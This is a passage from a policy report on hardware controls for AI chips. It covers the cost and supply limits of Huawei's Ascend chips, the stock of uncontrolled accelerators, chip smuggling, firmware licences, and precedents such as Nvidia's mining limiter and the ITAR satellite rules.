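About a third of these chips therefore need memory that Huawei can't reliably replace. The estimate of smuggled memory is very uncertain because Epoch AI derived it from unusual jumps in two distributors' revenue.

### How Ascend chips compare on cost

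The newest Ascend chips do about half as much arithmetic as an H100, which Nvidia began shipping in 2022. They do better on memory.

| | Ascend 950PR | Ascend 950DT | H100 | B300 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Computing power (H100 = 1) | 0.5 | 0.5 | 1 | 2.5 |
| Memory | 128 GB | 96–144 GB | 80 GB | 268 GB |
| Memory bandwidth | 1.6 TB/s | 4 TB/s | About 3 TB/s | 8 TB/s |
| Approximate price | Not known | $20,000 | $26,000 | $40,000 |

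Epoch AI assumed the price of the Ascend 950DT, so these comparisons are rough. Computing power equal to one H100 costs $40,000 with Huawei's chip and $16,000 with a B300. In the cost model, monitoring would have to take more than 60% of the B300's output to make the 950DT cheaper, which is far more than any proposed mechanism would take.

The comparison is much closer for generating text, which often depends more on memory bandwidth than on arithmetic. Both chips offer about 0.2 GB/s of bandwidth per dollar, so on chip prices alone, even a small logging overhead could make the Ascend chip cheaper for this work. Epoch AI cautions that Nvidia's better software makes the real difference larger than such figures suggest.

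The other case is a buyer in China, who can't legally get a B300. Since January 2026, the United States has considered licences to sell the H200 to Chinese customers case by case. The chips must pass through an American laboratory so that they incur a 25% tariff (Tang and Tran, *A Changing Export Control Landscape*, 2026). An H200 does as much arithmetic as an H100 and costs about $31,000, or nearly $39,000 if the buyer pays the whole tariff. The same arithmetic costs $40,000 on a 950DT. If the H200 became a governed chip, an overhead of about 3% would cancel the price advantage it has after the full tariff, though it would still have better software.

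Tang and Tran cite an estimate that the policy would let Chinese buyers import more than twice as many H200s as the number of comparable accelerators Chinese factories were likely to make in 2026. Licensed imports are therefore one of the few ways controls built into American chips could apply to much of China's computing power. But Beijing can refuse those imports, and the controls may encourage it to favour domestic chips.

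### Horinger

Huawei's data centre at Horinger in Inner Mongolia is an example of a large site without American chips. Cottier and Bye (2026) estimated its capacity in *What Huawei’s Horinger data center reveals about China’s compute gap*, written for Epoch AI. They counted the cooling units on its roofs in satellite images, worked out how much power the buildings could use, and combined this with Huawei's chip sales to estimate what was inside.

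The Horinger data centre has an estimated 105,000 Ascend 910Cs and 8,000 older 910Bs, equal to 81,000 H100s, with a range of 36,000 to 141,000. It is probably one of the largest AI data centres in China, but it has only about 7% of the computing capacity of the world's largest, SpaceX's Colossus 2 in Tennessee.

It is also expensive and uses a lot of power. Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger* puts the capital cost at $6.4 billion and the computing equipment's power use at 170 megawatts. That is $79,000 and 2.1 kilowatts for each H100's worth of computing. A B300 needs less than 0.8 kilowatts for the same work, even with an allowance for cooling.

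The extra electricity costs little relative to the price of the hardware, as long as the power is available. At 10 cents per kilowatt-hour, 2.1 kilowatts costs about $7,400 over four years, compared with about $2,700 for the B300. China is adding generating capacity quickly, and Yew and Wen (2026), in *In the AI race with the US, this is the one advantage*, say this could help it narrow the AI gap.

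Even with 7% of the leader's capacity, Horinger could do a great deal of training. At 40% of their rated speed, as in the earlier H100 example, its chips would reach 10^25 FLOP in under four days and 2.5 × 10^26 FLOP in ninety days. At half that speed, they would take about a week to reach 10^25 FLOP. Horinger is far too small to match the frontier, but a fixed threshold of 10^25 FLOP would hardly constrain its owner if nobody outside China could inspect the site.

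### Running and training models on Ascend

Huawei makes up for weak chips by connecting more of them. Its CloudMatrix 384 joins 384 Ascend 910Cs with fast optical links. According to SemiAnalysis' *Huawei AI CloudMatrix 384*, each chip has only a third of the performance of a chip in Nvidia's 72-chip GB200 system, but the whole system has almost twice the computing power. A newer system, due at the end of 2026, connects up to 8,192 Ascend 950s. At 40% of its rated speed, one such system could perform 10^25 FLOP in about seventy days.

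Achieving 40% would be difficult because data moving between distant chips has to share parts of the larger system's hierarchical network and may be delayed. Epoch AI notes that Huawei hasn't published the measurements needed to judge how serious the delays are.

Software has been an even bigger obstacle. When the Chinese company DeepSeek tried to train its R2 model on Ascend chips, Huawei sent engineers to help, but they still couldn't complete a training run, and DeepSeek went back to Nvidia. More recently, another Chinese company, Meituan, claimed to have trained a model with a trillion weights on 50,000 domestic accelerators. Tech Buzz China's *The DeepSeek Leak and China’s AI Hardware Claims* leaves open whether that claim is technically plausible. If Meituan is right, and each accelerator was half as fast as an H100, its cluster was about eight times as powerful as the one in the 3,200-chip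 example.

The evidence that Ascend chips can run finished models is much stronger. In December 2026, DeepSeek said that its V4.1 Flash model was handling substantial live traffic on Ascend 950 hardware, and released the code it uses to do this. TechNode's *DeepSeek opens production inference code for Huawei Ascend chips* (2026) reports that over two hours of operation, requests averaged about 98,000 tokens, half of them got a first response within 277 milliseconds, and the model then produced about 138 tokens a second.

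DeepSeek reported these figures itself, and the workload was favourable. According to *DeepSeek开源昇腾推理代码* (2026), an article on the Chinese site 凤凰网, the system had already processed 97.2% of the input and could reuse the stored results. The chips therefore had to process fewer than 3,000 new tokens in an average request. Even so, the figures describe a commercial service, unlike many earlier claims about Chinese hardware.

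Analysts disagree about how mature Huawei's software is. Epoch AI considers Huawei's CANN years behind Nvidia's CUDA. In *The Huawei-DeepSeek Symbiosis*, Shan and Patel (2026) call Huawei's ecosystem "already mature and well developed" and expect DeepSeek to rely mainly on it by 2027 or 2028. DeepSeek's live service supports Shan and Patel's view on inference. For training, the best-documented case is the failed R2 run, which supports Epoch AI's view but happened before much of the recent work on the software.

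### The chokepoints in Huawei's supply chain

Three stages of manufacturing limit how many Ascend chips Huawei can make and how good they are.

Only the Dutch company ASML makes extreme ultraviolet lithography machines, the most advanced tools for printing circuits on silicon. Export controls keep them out of China, so SMIC, the foundry that Huawei relies on, has to expose each layer several times with older machines. Epoch AI expects this to hold SMIC to roughly 5-nanometre technology until at least the end of the decade. SMIC currently fits about 113 million transistors into a square millimetre, half as many as the TSMC process used for Nvidia's newest chips.

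The older method also lowers the yield, which is the share of dies that work. If defects are scattered evenly across a wafer, the chance that a die has none falls exponentially with its area:

yield = e^(−defect density × die area)

In an example from Epoch AI, a defect density that lets 70% of Huawei's 137 mm² phone chips work would leave only 12% of 800 mm² dies working. By the same formula, about 18% would work at 665 mm², the die size in the Ascend 910C, and about 35% at 400 mm², the die size in the 950. Huawei's real yields aren't public, but the higher yield of smaller dies explains why it chose one for its newer chip. Shan and Patel report that only a fraction of the 950's dies and memory stacks meet the target specification, and that Huawei sells weaker ones in lower-grade versions.

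Memory is the tightest limit for now. Chinese firms stockpiled about 13 million stacks of foreign HBM before American export controls took effect, and Epoch AI expects the stockpile to run out in 2026. Huawei will then depend on smuggling and on two Chinese makers, CXMT and the much smaller XMC, which have only recently begun to increase production.

Epoch AI compares Nvidia with an Ascend line that uses only Chinese HBM. In 2026, Nvidia has 73 times as much usable HBM and gets 2.7 times as much computing power from each gigabyte, so it produces almost 200 times as much total computing power. By 2028, its advantage in HBM falls to 11 times, but its advantage per gigabyte grows to 9 times, so its total is still about 100 times as large. Huawei could therefore still produce only about 1% as much computing power as Nvidia after Chinese memory makers close most of the gap in HBM, because SMIC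 can't make processors good enough to use the memory well.

Advanced packaging, which joins the processor dies and memory into one device, is the weakest of the three chokepoints. Chinese firms have decades of experience in packaging, and most of the tools for bonding dies together are outside the export controls. Besi, a leading maker of these tools, saw China's share of its sales rise from about 27% in the first half of 2025 to 45% in the fourth quarter. Huawei plans to use bonding to stack processor dies, which would raise the number of transistors per square millimetre without better lithography. The first Ascend chip built this way is due in 2030. But stacking hot processors is much harder than stacking memory, and a 2% die defect rate is a bigger problem for a large accelerator than for a phone chip.

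### How long the chokepoints might last

There is a strong case that evasion will stay rare and expensive for the rest of this decade. Epoch AI expects that Huawei, using only Chinese high-bandwidth memory (HBM), will make the equivalent of about 1 million H100s a year by 2028, little more than in 2026. Smuggling ten times as much HBM as China supplies to Huawei in 2028 would cost over $40 billion and raise Huawei's output to only 11% of Nvidia's.

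The Council on Foreign Relations' *China's AI Chip Deficit* argues that even if Huawei increased its output a hundredfold by 2027, it wouldn't reach half of Nvidia's. That is hard to reconcile with Epoch AI's estimates, in which a hundred times Huawei's 2026 output would equal 88 million H100s, almost four times what Nvidia makes in 2026. The claim fits those estimates better if the hundredfold increase is measured from only the chips that use Chinese HBM.

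The chokepoints nevertheless seem to be weakening. Chinese accelerators' memory bandwidth grew by about 24% a year between 2017 and 2025, according to Epoch AI's *Why China isn't about to leap ahead of the West on compute*. In September 2026, Huawei presented a faster schedule for its next chips (Somala and Bye, 2026, *How far behind Nvidia is Huawei?*). In an optimistic scenario for Chinese memory, Epoch AI calculates that Huawei could make the equivalent of 12–18 million H100s in 2030. Nvidia would still be far ahead, but this would be more than half of Nvidia's 2026 output, and all of Huawei's chips could be free of foreign controls.

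This evidence suggests that packaging already provides little protection, memory will remain the main limit until about 2028, and lithography will hold Huawei back until at least 2030 and probably for some years after. Barnett notes that new ways of making semiconductors have historically taken decades to mature, so Huawei is unlikely to overcome the lithography limit suddenly.

That timing is a problem for hardware controls because the chokepoints are strongest while there are few governed chips to evade. On Ansari's schedule, governed chips would become widespread between late 2031 and 2034, after the memory shortage has probably eased and perhaps as the lithography limit starts to weaken.

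Scarcity also limits some buyers more than others. A rival state that wants to match the frontier needs millions of accelerators, and Huawei can't supply them. Someone who wants to cross a fixed threshold of 10^25 FLOP needs about 6,400 Ascend 950s, or 0.4% of Huawei's 2026 output, at the efficiency assumed for the H100s. At $20,000 each, the chips would cost $128 million, about twice as much as the gaming cards for the same run, but they would have fast links and support from the manufacturer.

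Whether a buyer could get those 6,400 chips depends largely on the Chinese government and on Huawei, which has far more demand at home than it can meet. Foreign developers may be able to rent chips without the controls instead of importing them. TechNode reports that Huawei Cloud has begun offering Ascend 950 computing to overseas markets.

China's supply chain is concentrated too. SMIC makes most of the processors for Huawei's newest chips, and CXMT makes most of the domestic HBM. If China joined an agreement, it could require at those factories the same mechanisms that Taiwan required at TSMC, and inspectors would have only a few sites to visit.

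## How long would chips already sold remain a way round the rules?

A mandate at the foundry affects only chips not yet made. Every accelerator already sold stays unconstrained until it wears out or its owner installs new firmware. These chips are numerous, and their fast links and mature software make them better than gaming cards or Ascends for a developer who wants to avoid controls.

### The installed base in late 2026

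Epoch AI measures the world's stock of AI chips in H100-equivalents. It divides each chip's peak rate of 8-bit arithmetic by the H100's, so a B300 counts as about 2.5. According to Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026), chip companies had sold about 20 million H100-equivalents by the end of 2025, three times as many as a year earlier. Chips take months to install, so perhaps only 12–16 million of these were running.

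Two rough methods give similar totals for the end of 2026. Li, in *AI inference capacity grew 4.6× in one year*, reports that computing capacity grew 2.6-fold in a year, which would bring the total to the equivalent of 52 million H100s. The second method starts with Nvidia's expected output for 2026, which equals 23 million H100s. Epoch AI's *What you need to know about AI chips* (2026) attributes about two-thirds of the world's AI compute to Nvidia. If that share also applies to new chips, the industry would add about 35 million in 2026, for a total of 55 million.

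A third figure is harder to interpret. *US dominates world's largest AI data centers* (Liang, 2026) reports that more than 60 large sites had the equivalent of 12 million H100s in July, about 27% of the world's deployed AI compute. That implies a worldwide total of about 44 million, while Li's growth rate would give about 35 million for July. The 12 million may include sites still under construction.

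A reasonable round figure for late 2026 is therefore 50 million H100-equivalents, though it could easily be 10 million too high or too low. It leaves out gaming cards, since Epoch AI's *AI Chip Sales* covers only dedicated accelerators from Nvidia, Google, Amazon, AMD and Huawei. It also doesn't subtract scrapped chips, which Epoch AI thinks make little difference because most sales happened in the last two years. A ninety-day run of 10^25 FLOP needs 3,200 H100s, so the world's stock could do more than 15,000 such runs at once.

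A few companies own most of the world's AI computing power. Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle held 71% at the end of 2025, up from 63% in early 2024, according to Epoch AI. Google had about a quarter of the total. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners Explorer* (2026) puts Chinese companies' share at just over 5%, excluding smuggled chips and computing they rent abroad. Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, give China about 10% of the compute sold since 2022 and the United States 72%. They count chips by where they ended up rather than by who bought them, so smuggling could explain much of the difference.

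If those five companies still own 71%, the many other owners, who are harder to supervise, have about 15 million H100-equivalents, and the 10^25 FLOP run would need only 0.02% of that.

### How fast governed chips would outnumber them

Ansari's schedule allows 18 months to four years for development, a range taken from CNAS, and about four more years for the chips to spread. If work began in January 2027, the first governed chips would arrive between mid-2028 and the end of 2030, and they would be widespread between mid-2032 and the end of 2034.

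CNAS points out that governments could require chips to contain the controls first and agree on the rules for using them later. In the meantime, chips without the controls would become a smaller share of the total.

Suppose that from some date every new chip is governed, and that the world's total compute grows by a factor of g each year. After t years, the unconstrained share is at most

1 ÷ g^t

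This is an upper limit because owners will have scrapped some of the old chips. The table gives the result for three growth rates and for a slump in which factories make no more compute each year than in the year before the mandate.

| Growth in total compute | After 1 year | 2 years | 3 years | 4 years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Doubles every year | 50% | 25% | 12.5% | 6% |
| 2.6-fold a year | 38% | 15% | 6% | 2% |
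| 3.3-fold a year | 30% | 9% | 3% | 1% |
| Annual production stops growing | 62% | 45% | 35% | 29% |

Li's 2.6-fold rate is the best guide to recent growth. Emberson's 3.3-fold rate, from *Global AI computing capacity is doubling every 7 months*, is an average since 2022 that includes an exceptional surge in 2023.

Four years is long enough for governed chips to take over if growth continues, but much too short if the AI boom ends. Epoch AI expects capital spending on AI to approach $1 trillion a year in 2026, almost 1% of world output, and warns that it may not keep growing rapidly after that. A slump would slow the growth of AI but also keep old chips important for longer.

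Old chips' share of the world's capacity would shrink faster for running AI agents. Li found that capacity for this work grew 4.6-fold in a year, because newer chips have improved in memory and communication as well as arithmetic. At that rate, chips without built-in controls would provide about 5% of the capacity after two years and 0.2% after four.

The calculation also assumes that every new chip is subject to the mandate. Huawei's chips make up about 3% of the compute the industry is adding in 2026. If the same share of new compute stayed outside the rules and total compute grew 2.6-fold a year, the unconstrained share after four years would be 5% instead of 2%. During the fourth year, the new unconstrained chips would come to have more computing power than the entire old stock.

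### The old stock shrinks slowly

The percentages in the table fall because total compute grows, while the old chips keep working. If total compute doubles every year from 50 million H100-equivalents at the end of 2026, about 140 million will be unconstrained when the earliest governed chips ship in mid-2028. If development takes the full four years, the figure will be 800 million. Once governed chips ship, the unconstrained share falls at the same rate in both cases, but the longer development time leaves almost six times as much compute outside the rules.

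Scrapping would take years to shrink the stock of chips already sold by much, because most of the chips in a fast-growing stock are new. With yearly doubling, half of the compute is less than a year old and three-quarters is less than two years old. If each chip lasts six years, three-quarters of the old compute would still work four years after the mandate, and the last of it would fail two years later, between mid-2034 and the end of 2036. Actual lifetimes are uncertain. Epoch AI says only that AI hardware generally lasts several years and that the exact figure is controversial.

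Chips leave frontier training sooner than that. Epoch AI found a median of 3.9 years between a leading chip's release and the publication of the last frontier model trained on it. The time to the end of training is probably a little shorter, because models are usually published weeks or months after training ends.

Owners also have a reason to replace working chips. Leading chips do about 40% more computing per watt each year, so after four years new chips can do almost four times as much computing on the same grid connection. But a company that replaces its old chips can sell them. The most eager buyers may be those who want to avoid monitoring, so the chips could pass from a cloud company known to regulators to an owner they don't know about. Tracking such sales would require a registry of old chips as well as new ones.

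### Is it enough to govern new chips?

In *The Open-Weight Paradox* (2026), Vinicius Santana Gomes, an adviser to the government of Brazil's Federal District, accepts that a significant fraction of the world's compute would be outside any hardware regime for years, but doesn't consider this fatal to hardware governance. The paper compares hardware governance to the Montreal Protocol, which phased out ozone-destroying chemicals, and to the end of leaded petrol. In both cases, governments set stricter standards for new production and tolerated a transition of several years. Gomes argues that governments likewise need to cover only the new compute added each year, and that the unconstrained share will fall as governed chips spread.

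Gomes treats smuggling as a residual risk that export enforcement, ownership tracking and inspections can reduce. The paper also compares hardware controls to door locks, which are worth having even though they don't prevent every burglary.

The table supports Gomes's claim that the share will fall, provided that production keeps growing and nearly all new chips comply. That may be enough for an agreement meant to stop rival states from secretly racing ahead, because a fixed stock of old chips becomes less useful for that purpose every year. Compute for frontier training is growing four- to fivefold a year. At that rate, a hidden cluster that could match the largest training run when the mandate began would manage only about 5% of the largest run two years later.

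The comparison with leaded petrol fails for a fixed threshold. The harm from lead depends on the total amount cars emit, so replacing 94% of the cars removes most of the harm. But a single forbidden training run of 10^25 FLOP needs only a few thousand chips. If 140 million H100-equivalents were unconstrained at the start of the mandate, they would be enough for more than 40,000 such runs. Four years later they would be only 6% of the world's compute, but those that still worked would be enough for almost as many runs.

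An old chip in effect improves with age, because researchers find ways to get the same results with less computing. Suppose the compute needed to train a model of a given ability halves every year. A model that needed 3,200 H100s for ninety days when the mandate began would need 200 for the same time four years later.

The halving is only an illustration, and the price of running a model has fallen much faster. Gomes cites Stanford's AI Index, which found that the price of running a model as good as GPT-3.5 fell more than 280-fold between November 2022 and October 2024. Hardware costs fell by about 30% a year, which explains only a small part of that drop. Training may not have improved as quickly. Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, reports that the price of a given level of AI performance is falling faster than prices did for any earlier transformative technology.

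Governing only new chips therefore works for rules whose threshold rises with the frontier, though old chips would still pose a danger for perhaps two years after the mandate begins. If the threshold is fixed, old chips remain a way round the rules until nearly all of them have worn out, and by then a developer may need very few chips to train a model that regulators once thought worth watching.

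Gomes also wants the initial rules to be light, because heavy compliance costs would push users towards chips outside the regime. Developers would have to keep signed records of large training runs, tie the most capable models to approved machines, and have their chips check in regularly.

For lawful buyers of new chips, technical progress should outweigh a moderate burden from built-in controls. Epoch AI finds that chips' performance per dollar doubles about every two and a half years. Confidential computing mode cuts training output on B200s by 10–13%, which equals five or six months of progress at that rate. A buyer who chose a two-year-old design to avoid the overhead would usually lose more than they gained, unless the old chips were heavily discounted.

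### Smuggled chips

Smuggled chips don't add to the world total, because the sales figures already include them, but smuggling has moved them to owners a regulator can't reach.

CNAS's *Countering AI Chip Smuggling Has Become a National Security Priority* (2025) estimated that smugglers took between 10,000 and several hundred thousand AI chips to China in 2024, with a median of 140,000. The figures come from a simulation that extrapolates from known cases, so they are much less certain than a count. At the median, smuggled chips made up about 10% of the training capacity China acquired that year, with a range of 1% to 40%.

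CNAS also looked at 132 advertisements for export-controlled chips on three Chinese marketplaces. The sellers' claims implied a total stock of around 100,000 H100s, but CNAS describes these data as patchy and probably unreliable. Smuggling is profitable. CNAS estimates that smugglers probably earned about $140 million in three reported cases, while the US agency responsible for export controls had about $55 million a year to enforce them.

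The latest estimates are higher. Epoch AI calculates that smugglers had brought between 290,000 and 1.6 million H100-equivalents into China by the end of 2025. Its median estimate is 660,000, about a third of all the computing power in the country. The bottom of the range is close to the total from known allegations, so if the median is right, more than half of all smuggling has gone unreported.

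Stewart reports trade data suggesting that $3 billion of chips reached China illegally through Malaysia. At $26,000–40,000 each, that would be 75,000–115,000 chips, or fewer if the $3 billion includes servers.

The median of 660,000 is just over 1% of the world's compute in late 2026, but it is 200 times what the 10^25 FLOP run needs. Smuggling alone has therefore supplied enough unconstrained chips to defeat a fixed threshold.

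Almost all of these chips are unconstrained because today's accelerators are made without an active control that could stop them. If every new chip needed a licence that expires, a smuggled one would slow down or stop when its licence ran out, without the regulator having to find it. Petrie explains that no signal can reliably switch off a shielded chip in an unknown place with no internet connection, so the off-switch design makes "off" the default.

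The buyer would then have to evade the export rules and also defeat the control on every chip in the cluster. Petrie's design is meant to withstand a secret $1 billion project to unlock 10,000 or more chips. Location verification alone would give much less protection, because a smuggled chip could still compute after it stopped responding to location checks.

After a mandate, smugglers would probably look for old chips instead of new ones. About 18% of the compute sold since 2022 is in neither the United States nor China, going by Bogaart and colleagues' percentages. That would be about 9 million H100-equivalents in late 2026, and smugglers could still buy those chips years later. Prices might rise as the supply shrank, making evasion more expensive but also giving owners a stronger reason to sell.

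### Adding controls to old chips

Governments could shorten the transition by having owners install controls on the chips they already have. CNAS suggests firmware updates that would give exported chips an early version of an operating licence, linked to the terms of the export licence. According to Petrie, the fastest kind of off-switch to deploy is a firmware one that uses a chip's existing security hardware.

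If the five largest owners installed such an update on all their chips, the unconstrained share would fall to 29% almost at once. If total compute doubled every year, new governed chips would take nearly two years to bring the share that low. The update would also reduce the amount of unconstrained compute, which new chips can't do. But those five companies are already the easiest for a government to supervise by other means.

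Other owners have little reason to cooperate, since a chip that works today will keep working with its current firmware. Old chips lack the security module that CNAS proposed for enforcing updates. Nvidia could refuse support and new software to owners who declined the update, which would eventually persuade most commercial operators, but not someone keeping chips for a forbidden run. Smuggled chips would be unlikely to get the update. Even Fleet Intelligence covers only about 1% of the AI chips that Nvidia had shipped by late 2025.

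Firmware controls are also easier to defeat. Petrie warns that a sophisticated physical attack could succeed by breaking a single component. The embedded off-switch avoids this weakness but must be built into new chips, so no update can add it to an H100. Gomes expects that existing hardware could perform only some of flexHEG's functions.

Firmware licences would help most on future chips. If the stock of compute doubles every year, chips sold after 2026 will make up almost two-thirds of it by mid-2028 and 94% by the end of 2030. Manufacturers could ship these chips with the licence already installed, so no one would have to persuade owners to install it. A determined state might still break the lock, but the lock would stop many commercial buyers while the stronger hardware was in development.

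Waiting has already added to the stock of chips without controls. CNAS proposed firmware licences in January 2024, initially for exports to places with a high risk of diversion. At the end of 2024, the world's stock of AI compute was under 7 million H100-equivalents. If manufacturers had put the licences on every new accelerator from the start of 2025, licensed chips would provide more than 85% of the world's AI compute in late 2026.

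## Have earlier controls pushed buyers towards unrestricted products?

No government has yet required built-in controls across a whole generation of AI chips, so nobody knows how buyers would respond. The closest evidence comes from earlier restrictions that made a product less useful or harder to buy. In 2021 Nvidia made its gaming cards slower at mining cryptocurrency. In 1999 the United States put commercial satellites under its arms-export rules, and since 2022 it has limited which AI chips China can buy. In all three cases some buyers turned to other products, but often for reasons that had little to do with the restriction.

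### Nvidia's mining limiter

Miners of the cryptocurrency Ethereum earned money by running a repetitive calculation as fast as possible, and gaming graphics cards ran it quickly. In early 2021, Nvidia's newest cards were almost impossible to find at their official prices, partly because miners were buying them, according to HotHardware's *Gigabyte GeForce RTX 3060 Lite Hash Rate Cards Bring Relief*.

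Nvidia responded by making one card, the RTX 3060, less attractive to miners. Wuebbling (2021) explained in *GeForce Is Made for Gaming, CMP Is Made to Mine* that the card's software looked for signs of Ethereum mining and cut the mining speed by about half. Games ran as fast as before. Nvidia also launched a separate line of mining processors, called CMP, which had no display outputs and no mining limit. In May it extended the limiter to newly made RTX 3060 Ti, 3070 and 3080 cards and had their boxes labelled "Lite Hash Rate". Cards that people already owned kept their full speed, according to NVIDIA's *A Further Step to Getting GeForce Cards into the Hands of Gamers*.

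In the cost model for gaming cards, a limiter that halves a card's output imposes a 50% overhead. This doubles the cost of each unit of mining, so a miner should have been willing to pay up to twice as much for an equivalent card without the limiter. Miners could buy older Nvidia cards, which still ran at full speed and sold at a premium second-hand, or AMD cards, since AMD said in March 2021 that it would not restrict mining on them.

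Few miners chose the CMP, the product Nvidia had designed for them. CMP sales came to about $550 million in Nvidia's 2022 financial year, compared with more than $12 billion for its gaming business, and had almost stopped by the final quarter. This was probably partly because miners could resell gaming cards to gamers, while a card with no display output was worth little to anyone except another miner.

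The limiter's effect is hard to see in price data. The German site 3DCenter tracked shops in Germany and Austria, where Nvidia's cards cost about three times their official prices in mid-May 2021 and about one and a half times by July. The newly limited cards arrived in between, but Ethereum also lost more than half its value in those weeks. When Ethereum recovered in the autumn, card prices rose again, to nearly twice the official level, although most new Nvidia cards now had the limiter. Prices seem to have followed mining profits much more closely than they followed the restriction. Demand from miners collapsed in September 2022, when Ethereum switched to a system that needs no mining.

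The limiter also didn't last. Some people had partly got round it by May 2021, according to Techgage's *NVIDIA to limit crypto hashing rate of newly manufactured RTX 3080*, and miners had defeated it completely about a year later. Nvidia spokesman Bryan Del Rizzo had said that a secure handshake between the driver, the chip and the firmware would stop anyone removing the limiter, as TechPowerUp reported.

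This is a discouraging precedent for firmware licences on existing chips, which would also depend on software in the owner's possession. It is a weaker guide to logging, because a miner's income fell in direct proportion to the card's speed, while a developer who loses 3% of a chip's output to monitoring has far less to gain by switching. Mining also needs almost no communication between cards, so miners could use any collection of old ones. AMD's refusal to adopt a similar control is the most relevant part of the precedent, because a control that only one manufacturer adopts gives its competitors a selling point.

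### Satellites built without American parts

American satellite makers had a similar problem, but theirs came from a law. In the 1990s, two US companies helped Chinese engineers investigate failed rocket launches, and Congress feared that the advice had improved China's missiles. It moved commercial communications satellites onto the list of weapons covered by the International Traffic in Arms Regulations (ITAR), effective March 1999. The owner of a foreign satellite with even a few listed American parts now needed US government permission to ship it to a launch site. In practice that ruled out Chinese rockets, which were cheaper than Western ones.

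The Franco-Italian manufacturer now called Thales Alenia Space responded with "ITAR-free" satellites, which were supposed to contain no controlled American parts. Chinese rockets launched several of them from the mid-2000s onwards, mostly for Asian operators and once, in 2011, for the European company Eutelsat.

American manufacturers lost market share over the same period. Ryan Zelnio, writing in *The Space Review* in 2006, put their average share of the commercial satellite market at 83% before the change and 50% after it. The Aerospace Industries Association, a trade group, later estimated that the manufacturers had lost $21 billion in revenue between 1999 and 2009.

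People disagree about how much of this the rules caused. The telecoms crash of the early 2000s reduced orders, so each year's market share depended on a few contracts. European manufacturers were improving anyway, with help from their governments. In a 2007 US government survey, American space companies blamed export controls for about $2.4 billion in lost foreign sales over four years, or roughly $600 million a year. The trade group's figure works out at about $2 billion a year.

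ITAR-free satellites explain very little of the decline. Thales Alenia Space built fewer than ten, while operators worldwide ordered roughly twenty large commercial satellites a year, so the ITAR-free line took at most about 5% of a decade's orders. If the rules caused most of the decline, they must have done so by frustrating ordinary buyers with American paperwork and delays. Those buyers could choose a European satellite that still contained American parts.

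The ITAR-free line ended in 2013, after US investigators found that some of the satellites contained controlled American components. In 2014 the United States moved most commercial satellites back to a less strict list, but it kept the ban on sending them to China.

An AI chip free of American technology would be much harder to make than a satellite free of it. A satellite buyer in 2005 could get an equally good product from Europe, whereas the best AI chip from outside the American-led supply chain does half as much arithmetic as an H100. TSMC's factories also use American equipment, so the United States could still restrict a European or Japanese chip made there without American parts. The satellite case is more useful as a warning that allies may not adopt the same controls. European governments never adopted the American rule, and European manufacturers gained the customers. If the United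 States required built-in controls and Taiwan and South Korea did not, their factories could sell to the buyers who objected.

### Chips designed to fit a threshold

US controls on AI chips have produced the clearest examples of products designed around a rule. The October 2022 rule applied to chips that had both a performance score of at least 4,800 and links to other chips with a speed of 600 GB/s or more. The score is the chip's operations per second, in trillions, multiplied by the number of bits in each operation. Nvidia needed to get below only one of these limits, and it chose to reduce the link speed.

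| Chip | Performance score | Link speed | Memory bandwidth |
|---|---|---|---|
| A100 | 4,992 | 600 GB/s | 2.0 TB/s |
| A800 (for China) | 4,992 | 400 GB/s | 2.0 TB/s |
| H100 | 15,832 | 900 GB/s | 3.4 TB/s |
| H800 (for China) | 15,832 | 400 GB/s | 3.4 TB/s |
| H20 (for China) | 2,368 | 900 GB/s | 4.0 TB/s |

The A800 and H800 could do arithmetic as fast as the chips they replaced. So 3,200 H800s could replace the 3,200 H100s in the earlier example, if their owner could work around the slower links between chips.

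In October 2023 the United States closed this gap by dropping the test of link speed. Any data-centre chip with a score of 4,800 or more now needed a licence, as did many weaker chips, depending on their performance density (the score divided by the chip's area). The relevant thresholds for a chip like the H20 were a score of 2,400 and a density of 3.2. Nvidia kept the H20 below both, with a score of 2,368 and a density of about 2.9. It also restored the fast links, which the rules no longer restricted, and added faster memory than the H100's.

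Designers can meet a threshold of this kind by giving up what it limits and keeping the rest. The 2023 rule limited arithmetic performance, so the best chip to sell under it had little of that and as much memory bandwidth as possible. Ning and Wentzlaff searched for the best designs the rules allowed and compared them with an existing restricted chip. Their designs were only 4% faster at reading a prompt, which mostly takes arithmetic, but 27% faster at writing the answer, which depends more on memory.

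Density limits may also lead designers to prefer a large, wasteful chip to a small, efficient one, because spreading the same performance over more silicon lowers the density. The larger chip is more expensive to produce but just as powerful.

Chinese developers trained strong models on the permitted chips. DeepSeek reported that it trained its V3 model on 2,048 H800s in about eight weeks. By the usual rule of six operations per weight per token, the training took 3.3 × 10^24 FLOP, a third of the 10^25 threshold. The H800's slower links did use up some computing capacity. DeepSeek's engineers set aside 20 of each chip's 132 processing units to manage communication, though developers using H100s also give up some capacity to this.

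Tencent's Hunyuan-Large is the best-known example involving the H20. *Whack-a-Chip* found a statement in the model's public files that Tencent had trained it on H20s, and concluded that better software can defeat limits on hardware. That conclusion goes too far, because the paper credits the H20 with three-quarters of the H100's performance, while its rated arithmetic speed is only about 15% of the H100's. By that measure, a developer would need around 21,000 H20s to do the work of 3,200 H100s. Chatham House's *AI export controls are not the best bargaining chip* (2026) makes the argument more carefully. It accepts that controls have limited Chinese companies' computing power, but points out that DeepSeek still released a competitive model far more cheaply than its American rivals.

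If a mandate for governed chips applied only above a performance threshold, accelerators designed to fall just under it would be legal, unconstrained and much better for training than gaming cards. A lower threshold would force an evader to buy more chips, but it would also bring more harmless users under the rules. The American experience suggests that a regulator should expect to revise its threshold within a year or so and include memory and link speed as well as arithmetic performance. The United States did roughly that in April 2025, when it required a licence for the H20 and for any other chip that matched its memory bandwidth or link speed.

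### China's questions about the H20

The United States reversed that decision in July 2025 and agreed to let Nvidia sell the H20 again. On 31 July the Cyberspace Administration of China, the country's internet regulator, summoned Nvidia to explain whether the chip contained "backdoors". The regulator cited calls by American lawmakers for tracking features in exported chips, and American experts who had said the technology to locate chips and shut them down remotely was mature. The lawmakers' main proposal was the Chip Security Act.

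Nvidia denied that its chips had any backdoor or kill switch, and nobody has published evidence that the H20 had one. According to press reports that August, Chinese authorities still advised companies to avoid the H20, especially for government work. In September they reportedly told the largest technology companies to stop ordering another chip made for China, the RTX Pro 6000D.

A proposal in Congress for built-in controls was enough for a foreign regulator to question a chip that had none. But the US commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick, had also provoked China that summer by saying on television that the aim was to sell the country enough to get its developers addicted to American technology. Some reports linked the new guidance to this remark.

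### The H200 in 2026

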